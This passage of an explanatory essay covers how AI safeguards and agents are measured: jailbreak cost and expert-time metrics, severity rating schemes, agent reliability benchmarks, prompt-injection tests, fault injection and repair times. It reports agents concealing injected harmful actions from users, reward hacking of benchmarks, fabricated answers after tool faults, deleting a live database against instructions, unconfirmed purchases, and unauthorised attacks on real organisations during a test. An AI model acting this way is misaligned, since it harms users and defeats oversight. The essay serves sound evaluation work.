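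AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that someone found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models, to help with cyberattacks. The jailbreak doesn't contradict the leaderboard, which reports only what one method found, but it shows why a buyer shouldn't read "over $14,200" as a guarantee.

The price of breaking a system can also fall suddenly. Finding the first jailbreak of a new kind might take months of research, but once someone publishes it, the next attacker only has to copy it. Even an unpublished jailbreak that costs $14,200 to find works out to $14.20 per person if 1,000 people share it. A developer can raise the price again by blocking the attack, so each price should be reported with the date it was measured.

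FAR.AI's prices date from July 2026. It plans to add new models as they appear, and developers have already released some. Gray Swan (2026), a security company whose own tracker includes tests of AI agents, reports results for two of these, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

### A minimum standard

FAR.AI published a pass mark, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, with its leaderboard. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found attack built from the 67 blocks can reliably get usable help from it with any of the five kinds of threat. Timm and colleagues say that other developers already use defences that stop these attacks, such as filters on inputs and outputs, and monitors that read a model's reasoning or internal signals.

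Like McGraw's "badness-ometer", the standard is more informative about models that fail than about models that pass, because failure shows that better engineering could have stopped a cheap, known attack. FAR.AI itself describes the standard as a floor.

The standard also can't measure over-refusal because all 360 requests are harmful, which could matter when comparing the two strongest models. When Timm and colleagues sent the requests without a jailbreak, Claude Fable 5's outer safeguards blocked 100% of them before the model produced an answer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the domain and set of requests. Matched harmless requests, like those in FORTRESS, would show whether the stricter blocking also stops legitimate questions.

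### Expert time

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how many hours of expert work it takes to break a system. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes two models released six months apart, one of which took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other for certain kinds of malicious request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a member of the Institute's team, gives times of ten minutes and seven hours, a ratio of 42.

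The Institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, so a yes-or-no test would show no progress over those six months. Measuring the expert time needed to break a system shows a great deal of progress. It also shows where developers put their effort. Davies reports that a jailbreak for biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content, and that models whose parameters anyone can download were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

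More capable models aren't automatically harder to break. In Davies's comparison, capability test scores explained less than 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance. He attributes improved resistance to deliberate engineering.

Counting hours of work captures the skill and effort that FAR.AI's price leaves out, but the count depends on who does the work. If the same team takes ten minutes to break one model and seven hours to break the next, the true improvement may be more than 42-fold, because the team learned from breaking the first. A less experienced team might take far longer on both. The team's access also matters. The Institute often works with developers, so its testers may know things that an outsider would have to discover.

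Luck also affects how long it takes to break a model. Suppose each time came from a single search that was equally likely to succeed in any minute, however long it had already lasted. The times for two equally robust models would then differ by a factor of 40 or more in about 5% of comparisons. Real searches are probably less random, because experts work through their ideas in order. Even so, several independent teams per model would give a much more reliable estimate than one, and a report should include the teams that gave up.

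The Institute's figures in hours shouldn't be converted into FAR.AI's figures in dollars, because they rest on different definitions of a universal jailbreak. Davies calls a jailbreak universal if it lets a user carry out a harmful process that takes many exchanges with the model. FAR.AI requires success on three quarters of a list of separate requests, so an attack could meet one definition but not the other.

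### Rating the jailbreak

A company that learns of ten jailbreaks has to decide which to fix first. The average cost of finding one doesn't help, because a jailbreak that costs little to find may unlock nothing dangerous. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that organisations need a standard way to describe severity to set priorities when a type of security problem will never be fully solved.

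The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, proposed such a scale in November 2026. Its Jailbreak Rating Framework covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four components, each with a score from 0 to 3:

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing better than existing tools offer | The model performs about as well as it would without safeguards |
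| Capability scope | It works for one action or target only | It works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model throughout | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a lot of money, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up and use it |

The first two components measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. The framework adds the two results to produce a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain also sets a floor and ceiling for the other scores, so a jailbreak that offers nothing new can't get a high rating just because it is easy to use.

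This is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10. The Forum's version more closely resembles a draft that Anthropic published earlier in 2026, after it restored access to Claude Fable 5. Tom's Hardware calls the two documents strikingly similar, but has no confirmation that one led to the other. The Forum's version is also a draft. It was open for comment until 21 December 2026, and the Forum advised against relying on the ratings before then.

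The score for capability gain depends on what attackers can already get elsewhere, and that baseline changes over time. A jailbreak that scores 2 in 2026 could score 0 in 2028 if free tools have caught up. Scoring this way is sensible for deciding what to fix today, but nobody can compare ratings from different years without knowing both baselines. One company's rating also depends on other companies' safeguards. If an attacker can get the same help from a badly protected model for $58, a jailbreak of a well-protected model adds little and may score close to 0.

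Adding the scores is harder to justify. They are *ordinal*, meaning that they rank jailbreaks but don't show how far apart they are. A gain of 3 is worse than a gain of 2, but it could be slightly worse or 100 times worse. Suppose jailbreak A scores 3, 1, 1 and 1, and jailbreak B scores 2, 2, 2 and 1. B has the higher total, 7 to 6. If the Forum had numbered the four levels 0, 1, 3 and 10, which keeps them in the same order, A would have the higher total, 13 to 10. The floor and ceiling prevent the worst results of this kind, but not all of them.

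Critics have long made the same objection to CVSS. Version 3, for example, turns an attack complexity of "low" into 0.77 and "high" into 0.44, then multiplies that number by others produced in the same way. A flaw with a score of 8 isn't twice as serious as one with a score of 4, even though the scores look like measurements. Version 4 instead bases its scores on experts' rankings of groups of flaws. The Forum's final rating is a word such as "critical", which at least doesn't imply more precision than the scores can support.

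Proportions are safer to add than ordinal scores, but someone still has to choose the weights. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10 by a weighted sum of the share of AI companies affected (25%), the share of models affected (15%), the share of subjects the jailbreak works for (30%) and the quality of the answers (30%). In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that affects three companies out of five and seven models out of ten, works for two subjects out of three and gives answers of 80% quality scores 6.95. A jailbreak that works perfectly for every subject, but only on one model from one company, would score 6.65. If that model were the most capable in the world, many people would want to fix the second jailbreak first.

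The Forum's framework rates individual jailbreaks rather than whole models. Business Standard describes its purpose as helping organisations find the most serious weaknesses and decide what to fix first. Ranking models by their number of "critical" jailbreaks would be unreliable, because that number depends on how hard people have looked. To compare two models, a tester would have to search both with the same methods and the same budget, and report the searches that found nothing.

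## How are agents that act over many steps tested?

A jailbreak test usually judges what a model writes, but an *AI agent* also takes actions. A program gives a language model a goal and a set of tools, such as a search engine or a booking system. The model selects an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the model marks the task as finished. Changing a customer's flight might take 20 steps.

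An agent's mistakes can do damage directly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Agents also read outside material that may contain hidden instructions, and the same agent can complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. A test that runs each task once, in a clean environment, misses most of these problems.

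### Errors over many steps

Suppose each of the 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time, and one failed step ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

The agent therefore fails nearly one task in five, although it almost never fails at an individual step. If each task took 100 steps, it would complete only 37% of them.

If each of the 20 steps fails on 1% of tasks, the agent will complete between 80% and 99% of tasks, whether or not the failures are independent. It will complete 80% if no two steps fail on the same task, and 99% if all 20 steps fail on the same tasks. Real agents are probably somewhere in between, because an agent that misreads a date early on will also search for flights on the wrong day.

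The assumption that one failed step ruins the task is more doubtful, because an agent may see an error message and try again. How well it recovers needs to be measured separately. Testers therefore usually run whole tasks instead of multiplying success rates for single steps.

### Succeeding every time

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind. An agent handles customer service requests for a shop or an airline, following the company's rules, while another language model plays the customer. At the end of the conversation, a program compares the company's database with the state it should be in. The retail part has 115 tasks and 15 tools, seven of which can change the data, according to *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents.

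Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure called *pass^k* (read "pass hat k"), which is the chance that an agent succeeds on *all* of $k$ runs of the same task. The older *pass@k* is the chance that it succeeds on *at least one*. If each run succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass}^k = p^k, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

The two measures move in opposite directions as $k$ grows. For eight runs:

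| Success rate on one run | At least one success in eight | Eight successes in eight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 43% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 92% |

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, suits a programmer who can generate eight versions of a program, test them and keep one that works. An airline needs something closer to pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, because each customer needs the agent to handle their own request correctly.

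The 43% applies to a task that the agent completes 90% of the time. An average of 90% over many tasks can give a higher pass^8. For example, if an agent always completes nine tasks out of ten and never completes the tenth, its average and its pass^8 are both 90%. For a given average, pass^8 is lowest when the agent is equally likely to complete every task. A company could have a person do the tenth task, but this doesn't work if any task might fail on any day.

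To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task $n$ times and counts the successes, $c$. The share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes is

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If four of five runs succeed, for example, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate for $k=2$ is 60%. The tester then averages the estimates across tasks.

In 2024, even leading agents such as GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks in τ-bench, and pass^8 for the retail tasks was below 25%. These numbers are old, but *CAST* still used the measure in August 2026. Some of the inconsistency comes from the model that plays the customer, which can word things differently on each run. Real customers also vary their wording, so a company would still want to know about the inconsistency.

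### A reliability profile

Rabanser and colleagues argue that success rates alone leave out much of what engineers in aviation or nuclear power mean by reliability. They propose 12 metrics in four groups:

| Group | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use a similar mix of actions, take the actions in a similar order, and cost about the same |
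| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, when data formats change, and when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate (calibration), whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination), and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks no rule, and how serious its violations are |

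An agent can have good calibration but poor discrimination, or the reverse. For example, an agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which tasks to check.

The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Each agent tried each task five times. Rabanser and colleagues also had GPT-4o reword every instruction in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats that the tools used. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

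The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, so that the model always picked its most likely next word. The runs still differed, which can happen because computers round numbers at each stage of a calculation, and the rounding can depend on how many other requests a server is handling. Reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so they ran on their default settings, and their consistency isn't entirely comparable with that of other models.

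Overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, although accuracy improved a great deal. There were moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The separate metrics show a more mixed picture:

- Calibration clearly improved, and the newest models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation.
- Outcomes remained inconsistent. Agents chose similar kinds of action on each run but took them in different orders.
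- Most models coped well with failed tools and changed formats, but many did worse after a simple rewording of the instructions.
- Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than older ones.

Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer than smaller ones, but smaller models were often at least as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a problem in more ways.

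The formula for outcome consistency suggests another possible reason. If $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of runs of task $t$ that succeed, the score is the average over all tasks of

$$(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

Five successes in five runs score 1, and so do five failures. Four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Over five runs, an agent with a 10% chance of completing every task would average about 0.71. If a better model raised that chance to 50%, the average would drop to 0.2, and at 90% it would be back at 0.71. A weak model can therefore earn a high score by reliably failing, and a flat score could hide real progress on tasks that older models never completed. (An earlier preprint calculated this metric incorrectly, so its consistency results shouldn't be mixed with those in the published version.)

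The predictability score also depends partly on accuracy. It is one minus the average squared difference between the agent's stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that completes half its tasks and always states 50% confidence scores 0.75. One that completes 90% and always states 90% scores 0.91, though neither can tell its successes from its failures. These two metrics are therefore only partly independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. Anyone comparing two agents should look at accuracy alongside each metric.

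They leave safety out of the overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have a high average. However, their separate safety score has the same weakness. The score is 1 minus the frequency of violations times their average severity, where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and a serious one as 1. An agent that commits a serious violation on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor violation on 4%, so a buyer needs the number of serious violations as well as the score.

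The study used only two benchmarks, with one supporting program for each, and a language model judged the safety violations. It excluded deliberate attacks, which require a different kind of test.

### Tests for hidden instructions

NIST also uses the term *agent hijacking* for prompt injection against an agent. AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) illustrates a basic test for it, in which each case combines two tasks. The *user task* is what the user asked for, such as summarising the day's emails. The attacker puts instructions for the *injected task*, such as sending a file to a stranger, in one of the emails. Programs then check separately whether the agent completed each task.

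Suppose an agent completes 75 of 100 user tasks when nobody attacks it. With the injections in place, the results might be:

| | Injected task completed | Injected task not completed |
|---|---|---|
| User task completed | 6 | 58 |
| User task not completed | 9 | 27 |

The attack success rate is 15%, and usefulness under attack is 64%, down from 75%. Testers need both numbers because an agent that does nothing would be perfectly secure. PIGuard gave Gemini 2.5 Pro its best protection but nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks it completed.

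The six cases in the top left corner may be the most dangerous, because the user gets the expected result and has no reason to look further. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested for this directly in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, using a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. The researchers work at Gray Swan, at AI companies whose models they tested, and at government institutes. In one scenario, an agent sorted email and the attacker tried to make it mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read.

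In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent both took the harmful action and concealed it from the user in its final reply. A program checked the action, and a separate judge scored the reply. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The concealment requirement lowered these rates. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but concealed it in only about half of those. The 16% figure is more relevant to someone worried mainly about lost money or files, because an attack can do harm even if the user notices it afterwards.

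The success rate also depends on the denominator. Participants made about 272,000 attempts but submitted only 67,634 of them for a ruling, and 8,648 succeeded. That is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. Success can also be counted by scenario. At least one attack worked against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that Dziemian and colleagues included in these results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

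A low success rate per attempt can still be a problem for an agent that reads thousands of messages. If ten malicious emails a day reached an agent and each had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success within 30 days would be 78%. The actual risk could be lower, because real attackers seldom know as much as the contestants, who saw the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger.

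More capable models weren't clearly safer. The correlation between success rates and scores on a difficult science test was −0.31, which could easily be chance with so few models. The developer seemed to matter more, since the Claude and GPT models had lower rates than models from other companies with similar science scores.

### Gray Swan's tracker

On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of AI models on 17 benchmarks, including one for prompt injection. According to iAfrica's summary of a TechCrunch report, prompt injection attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.3% of cases for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 94.3% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

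The ranking is easier to interpret than the size of the gap, which depends on the limit of 15 attempts. If attempts were independent and every case equally hard, Google's 2.3% within 15 attempts would mean about 0.16% per attempt, and NVIDIA's 94.3% would mean about 17%. NVIDIA's model is about 41 times as vulnerable as Google's over 15 attempts, but it would be more than 100 times as vulnerable on a single attempt. With unlimited attempts, both rates would approach 100%.

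The strength of the attacks matters just as much. Gray Swan's testing has produced at least three per-attempt attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5. The rate was 0.5% in the competition, which included attempts by beginners. It was 2.5% when Dziemian and colleagues ran a selection of attacks that had already worked on at least one model. The 4.7% that Anthropic reported comes from a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. All three are correct, but because the attacks differed in strength, comparing one model's 0.5% with another's 4.7% would not show which model is more robust.

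Gray Swan says its adversarial testing and its research with AI labs informed the prompt-injection benchmark. Its announcement doesn't give the number of scenarios or say whether the attacks adapted to each model or came from a fixed list. A buyer would need both facts to compare the tracker's rates with those from another test.

Gray Swan also has commercial ties to the companies it ranks. Its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers model developers evaluations, private red teaming and safety training, so the company could gain business when a model does badly in public. It developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with NVIDIA. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control, and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. NVIDIA's poor result is some evidence that the partnership didn't get it a favourable score.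 It would be stronger evidence if an unconnected team repeated the tests and got similar rates.

### Can the scores be trusted?

The tracker also measures *reward hacking*, in which an agent exploits a loophole in the scoring instead of doing the task. iAfrica reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. An agent that does this on an ordinary benchmark could score well without having the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

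The UC Berkeley exploits earned nearly perfect scores on eight agent benchmarks, which proves that the scoring could be abused. Establishing whether the agents on the public leaderboards cheated would require reading records of what those agents did, because the exploits alone don't show that.

A benchmark can also reward an agent that isn't trying to exploit it. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites a review in which Zhu and colleagues found flawed tasks in seven of ten agent benchmarks. In τ-bench, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. The benchmark checks only the final database, so an agent can do nothing and pass any task that should leave the database unchanged, such as one where company rules forbid the change a customer wants. If a real agent scores 50% and passes all the tasks that can be passed by doing nothing, it has completed only 12 of the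 other 62 tasks in every 100, or about 19%.

Other errors make agents look worse than they are. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys. Every model was more accurate on the 26 tasks than on the full 50. Calibration also improved, because a wrong answer key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident.

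The simulated customers are another source of error. Caban cites a study that compared them with real people from four countries on τ-bench's retail tasks. Changing the model that played the customer moved an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. The simulations made agents look too weak on hard tasks and too strong on moderately difficult ones.

Automatic scoring can also be consistent but wrong. Caban gives the example of a program that marks an answer about the capital of France correct if it contains the word "Paris". The program would accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time.

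Caban combines these problems in one formula. If $V_1$ is the validity of the tasks, $V_2$ the validity of the simulated users and $V_3$ the validity of the judging, each between 0 and 1, then the validity of the whole test is supposed to satisfy

$$V_{\text{total}} \le V_1 \times V_2 \times V_3$$

In an example with illustrative numbers, a test loses 30% of its validity through its tasks, 20% through simulation and 25% through judging. That leaves 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%. Caban calls the formula a conceptual bound, not a proved theorem, and says it assumes the losses are independent.

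That assumption can fail in either direction. Suppose validity means the share of test cases without a defect, and that the three stages introduce defects into 30%, 20% and 25% of cases. Then 42% of cases are valid if the defects are independent, 25% if they never overlap, and 70% if every case with a simulation or judging defect also has a flawed task. The last figure is well above the supposed upper limit. Such overlap is plausible because a vaguely worded task is hard for a simulated customer to act out and for a judge to score.

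Caban defines $V_1$ by how closely the tasks match an ideal set, and the other two factors as statistics of agreement. A product of such different quantities isn't a share of anything, so nobody could use it to correct a published score. It also doesn't show whether a score is too high or too low, and flaws can cause either error.

Caban does not calculate the total for any real benchmark. For three of the four benchmarks he examines, a fixed program does the scoring, so there is no second judge to compare it with and $V_3$ is undefined. His partial estimates also need care, because his figure for the tasks in τ-bench's retail part comes from the 38% result, which is about the airline part.

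The separate checks are more useful than the product. Before trusting an agent benchmark, a tester can run an agent that does nothing and see what it scores. Experts can read a sample of the tasks (Caban suggests 100), and people can replace the simulated customers in some of the runs (Caban suggests at least 50). Someone should also read the full records of a sample of successful runs, because the final database can be correct even if the agent read another customer's file to get there.

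## How is recovery from failure measured?

Attack tests and agent benchmarks usually stop once the system has failed. Resilience depends on what happens next, so to measure it a tester has to keep recording after the failure.

### The performance curve

The usual starting point comes from earthquake engineering. Bruneau and colleagues (2003) plotted the quality of a community's infrastructure over time, as a percentage of its normal level. The line drops when an earthquake strikes and climbs again as people make repairs. Engineers can take four measurements from this *performance curve*:

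- the *depth of loss*, or how far performance falls
- the *time to recover*
- the *area lost*, which combines depth and time
- the *level regained*, which may be lower or higher than before

If $Q(t)$ is performance at time $t$, the disturbance strikes at $t_0$ and recovery ends at $t_1$, the area lost is

$$\int_{t_0}^{t_1} \big(100 - Q(t)\big)\,dt$$

If performance falls by 40 points at once and recovers evenly over 10 hours, the lost area is a triangle of ½ × 40 × 10, or 200 point-hours. A fall of 20 points with an even recovery over 20 hours gives the same loss.

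A hospital and a web shop would rank these two failures differently. Suppose the hospital can cope with a loss of up to 25 points by postponing routine operations, but must turn away emergency patients beyond that. It would turn patients away for almost four hours in the 40-point failure and never in the 20-point one. The shop might prefer the 40-point failure if customers who can't place an order try again within half a day but go elsewhere after that.

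The area also depends on when the measurement stops. If performance settles at 95%, the area grows by five points every hour until measurement ends. A report should therefore give the level of performance regained separately.

The National Academies' *National Earthquake Resilience* (2011) found no standard metric for disaster resilience and linked this to the lack of an agreed definition. AI research has the same problem. *ResMAS* (2026), a study of teams of AI agents, defines resilience as the ability to keep functioning under perturbations, which is closer to robustness. The industry consortium MLCommons uses the word for how well safety scores hold up under attack. A high "resilience" score may therefore not measure recovery at all.

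### Recovery on a simulated power grid

Tjhay and colleagues measured the robustness and resilience of an AI system that other researchers had developed for power grid operators. They used a simulated network with 14 connection points and averaged the results over 35 runs. Each run lasted up to 8,064 five-minute steps, or 28 days.

Besides the random faults and the attacker that alters readings at every step, the tests use a third program that learns through trial and reward when and how to attack. It can alter readings by up to 10%, set them to zero or replace them with very large numbers.

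One study of a simulated power grid measured robustness by comparing disturbed and undisturbed runs on total reward (the simulator's score for running the grid well), the number of decisions that changed, and the time until a blackout. For resilience, it measured how far the reward fell, how long the fall and the recovery lasted, and the area between the reward curves of the two runs. It also measured how closely the state of the grid resembled its state in the undisturbed run.

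| Measurement | Random faults | Attack at every step | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until blackout, compared with an undisturbed run | Over 90%, except at the highest fault rate | Over 90% | Under 30% |
| Decisions changed per 1,000 steps | 6 to 34 | 1.7 | 53 |
| Drops in reward per 1,000 steps | 0.64 to 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Average steps for the grid's state to recover | 288 to 339 | 452 | 1,057 |

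The learned attack did by far the most damage but caused the fewest drops in reward, probably because a blackout ends the run and leaves no time for further drops. A resilience score therefore has to count the runs that never recovered, or the worst failures will raise the score.

The recovery times also depend on a debatable definition of when recovery ends. Tjhay and colleagues end it at the highest reward after the low point. If the reward is back to normal after 20 steps but peaks slightly higher after 400, the recovery time is 400 steps. A tester could instead end the recovery once performance has stayed above, say, 95% of normal for an hour.

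The area lost varied erratically with the fault rate. It was 47 per 1,000 steps when a new random fault had a 20% chance of starting at each step, 146 when the chance was 40%, and 55 when it was 60%. More faults should not make the loss smaller, so 35 runs were probably too few to measure it well.

### Injecting faults into AI agents

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that many faults are too rare or too dangerous for testers to wait for them in a live system. Testers therefore cause faults on purpose, a method called *fault injection*.

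*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four AI agents on 30 tasks involving files, databases and a local web server. In each run with a fault, a tool failed in one of nine ways, but every task was designed so that the agent could reach the right answer by another route. A separate AI model compared the agents' final answers with the correct ones across 2,100 runs. The table shows four of the nine faults.

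| Fault | Correct answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | Admitted failure or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool returns only part of the data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Tool returns corrupted data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Tool takes too long | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| System denies permission | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

Missing data was the most dangerous fault because nothing signalled an error. In one case, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. An agent that says it can't open a file is less useful than one that finds another way to do the task, but at least its user knows about the problem.

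The 38.3% probably understates the problem. In about 100 of the 324 runs meant to include this fault, it either never occurred or changed nothing. If all the wrong answers came from the remaining runs, about 56% of those runs gave a wrong answer.

It is harder to say how often the agents noticed a fault. In 91% of runs where a tool returned partial or corrupted data, the agents repeated the request at most once. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the agents accepted the bad data as valid. However, an agent could have noticed the problem and switched to another tool instead, and many of these runs ended with the right answer.

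The four models differed widely. DeepSeek-V4 answered 67.6% of faulted runs correctly and gave false answers in 5.5%, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered 18.9% correctly and gave false answers in 25.9%. The faults may not have caused all of Llama's failures, because a weak model also fails tasks when every tool works.

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor, which combined a stronger language model with ordinary code that checked whether the figures in an answer matched the tools' output. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and false ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. With partial data, false answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor started only after a visible error, so it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with partial data. An instruction to be honest didn't help in these runs, since an agent can't report missing data it hasn't noticed.

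Measuring recovery requires deciding which actions count as recovery. In one test, DeepSeek-V4's success rate after a "permission denied" error rose from 9.7% to 81.9% when researchers let agents change file permissions. Changing the permissions counted as a repair in this test, but if an administrator at a real company had locked the file on purpose, the same action would be a security breach.

### Faults in teams of agents

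Several agents can also work together, for example with one collecting evidence and another checking it. Zhou and colleagues damaged the messages between such agents in 100 tasks. Of the 15,882 runs in which a fault took effect, about 80% failed. Among the failures with complete records, 20.7% were *silent*, meaning the system carried on without an immediate warning. The silent share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing, but zero when the final handover of evidence was lost or late.

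These failure rates partly reflect strict scoring. A run could count as failed because required evidence was missing, even if its answer was right.

The arrangement of the agents affected recovery more than the choice of model did. In two arrangements, the evidence could reach the deciding agent by only one route, and about 3% of faulted runs succeeded. In the third, a copy of the evidence also went directly to that agent, and 53% succeeded. Switching to the third arrangement rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs, while switching models rescued at most 4.5%. The test design favoured this result, because most of the faults struck after the point where the copy branched off. When the same fault reached every route, even the combined protections rescued none of 18 runs.

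In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one member of each team produce errors. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in flat teams and 23.7% in chains where each agent passes its work to the next. Zhou and colleagues' hierarchical arrangement was one of the two that did badly, but its supervisor depended on one worker, whereas the lead agent in Huang and colleagues' hierarchical teams saw several agents' answers to the same problem. Both results suggest that a team recovers best when it has a second, undamaged source of the same information.

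Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old, but newer and larger models may still have the same problem. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) compared two sizes of the same open model over 1,350 runs. When tools failed, the larger model kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one.

### Repairing a safeguard

The performance curve also applies to safeguards against misuse. Once someone finds a bypass, the safeguard is weaker against everyone who knows about it until the developer notices and repairs the weakness. A tester can measure the time to detect the bypass, the time to repair it, whether the repair stops variants of the attack, and how much the repair worsens the service for ordinary users.

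Developers rarely publish detection times. One of the clearest examples comes from an accident during testing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test of AI agents' hacking skills with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project.

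This activity began on 25 July and was detected about three days later, on 28 July, when general network monitoring triggered an alert. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour, so a faster shutdown would have made almost no difference. A human volunteer on the software project refused the malicious code. AISI acknowledges that monitoring designed for the test could have caught the behaviour sooner.

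Repair times are easier to find. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an attack on ChatGPT Agent by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The attack combined two software flaws with agent hijacking and worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day after they were reported. The security company Aurascape says OpenAI took up to two weeks to fix a different flaw in ChatGPT Agent, which Aurascape had reported in August 2025.

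In both cases, the repair time was measured from when an outsider reported the flaw, so the figures don't show how long users had been exposed or how long OpenAI would have taken to find the flaw on its own. Companies also have more reason to publicise quick repairs than slow ones.

A quick repair may not last. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025) reports that OpenAI patched a weakness that could have let attackers extract users' emails. The security company Radware, which found the weakness, later revived the attack "with modest effort", according to a reposted news article, *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*. If so, the original repair time measured only how quickly OpenAI blocked one version of the attack.

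*Rapid Response* (2024) tested repairs against variants. Researchers gave several defences examples of new jailbreaks, then measured how often similar attacks and altered versions succeeded. Given one example of each jailbreak strategy, two defences cut the success rate of similar attacks more than 15-fold. One of these, which searches for patterns in the text, did noticeably worse against altered versions. The other, a retrained filter, held up best. A developer could publish the same comparison after each real repair, but this seems rare.

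The disruption to users can be larger than the original fault. In June 2026, the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 after someone reported a bypass of its safeguards. Anthropic said that testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. The order barred foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. The suspension lasted 19 days (McCann, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*).

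On a performance curve for the service, this is a fall of 100 points for 19 days. The service's return also depended on the government lifting its order, so the 19 days don't measure how long the repair took. Performance also returned to a lower level for some users. The Decoder reports that the new filter blocks the reported bypass but rejects harmless programming tasks more often. To measure that loss, Anthropic would have to publish the refusal rate for the same harmless tasks before and after the change.

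### Why testing the model is not enough
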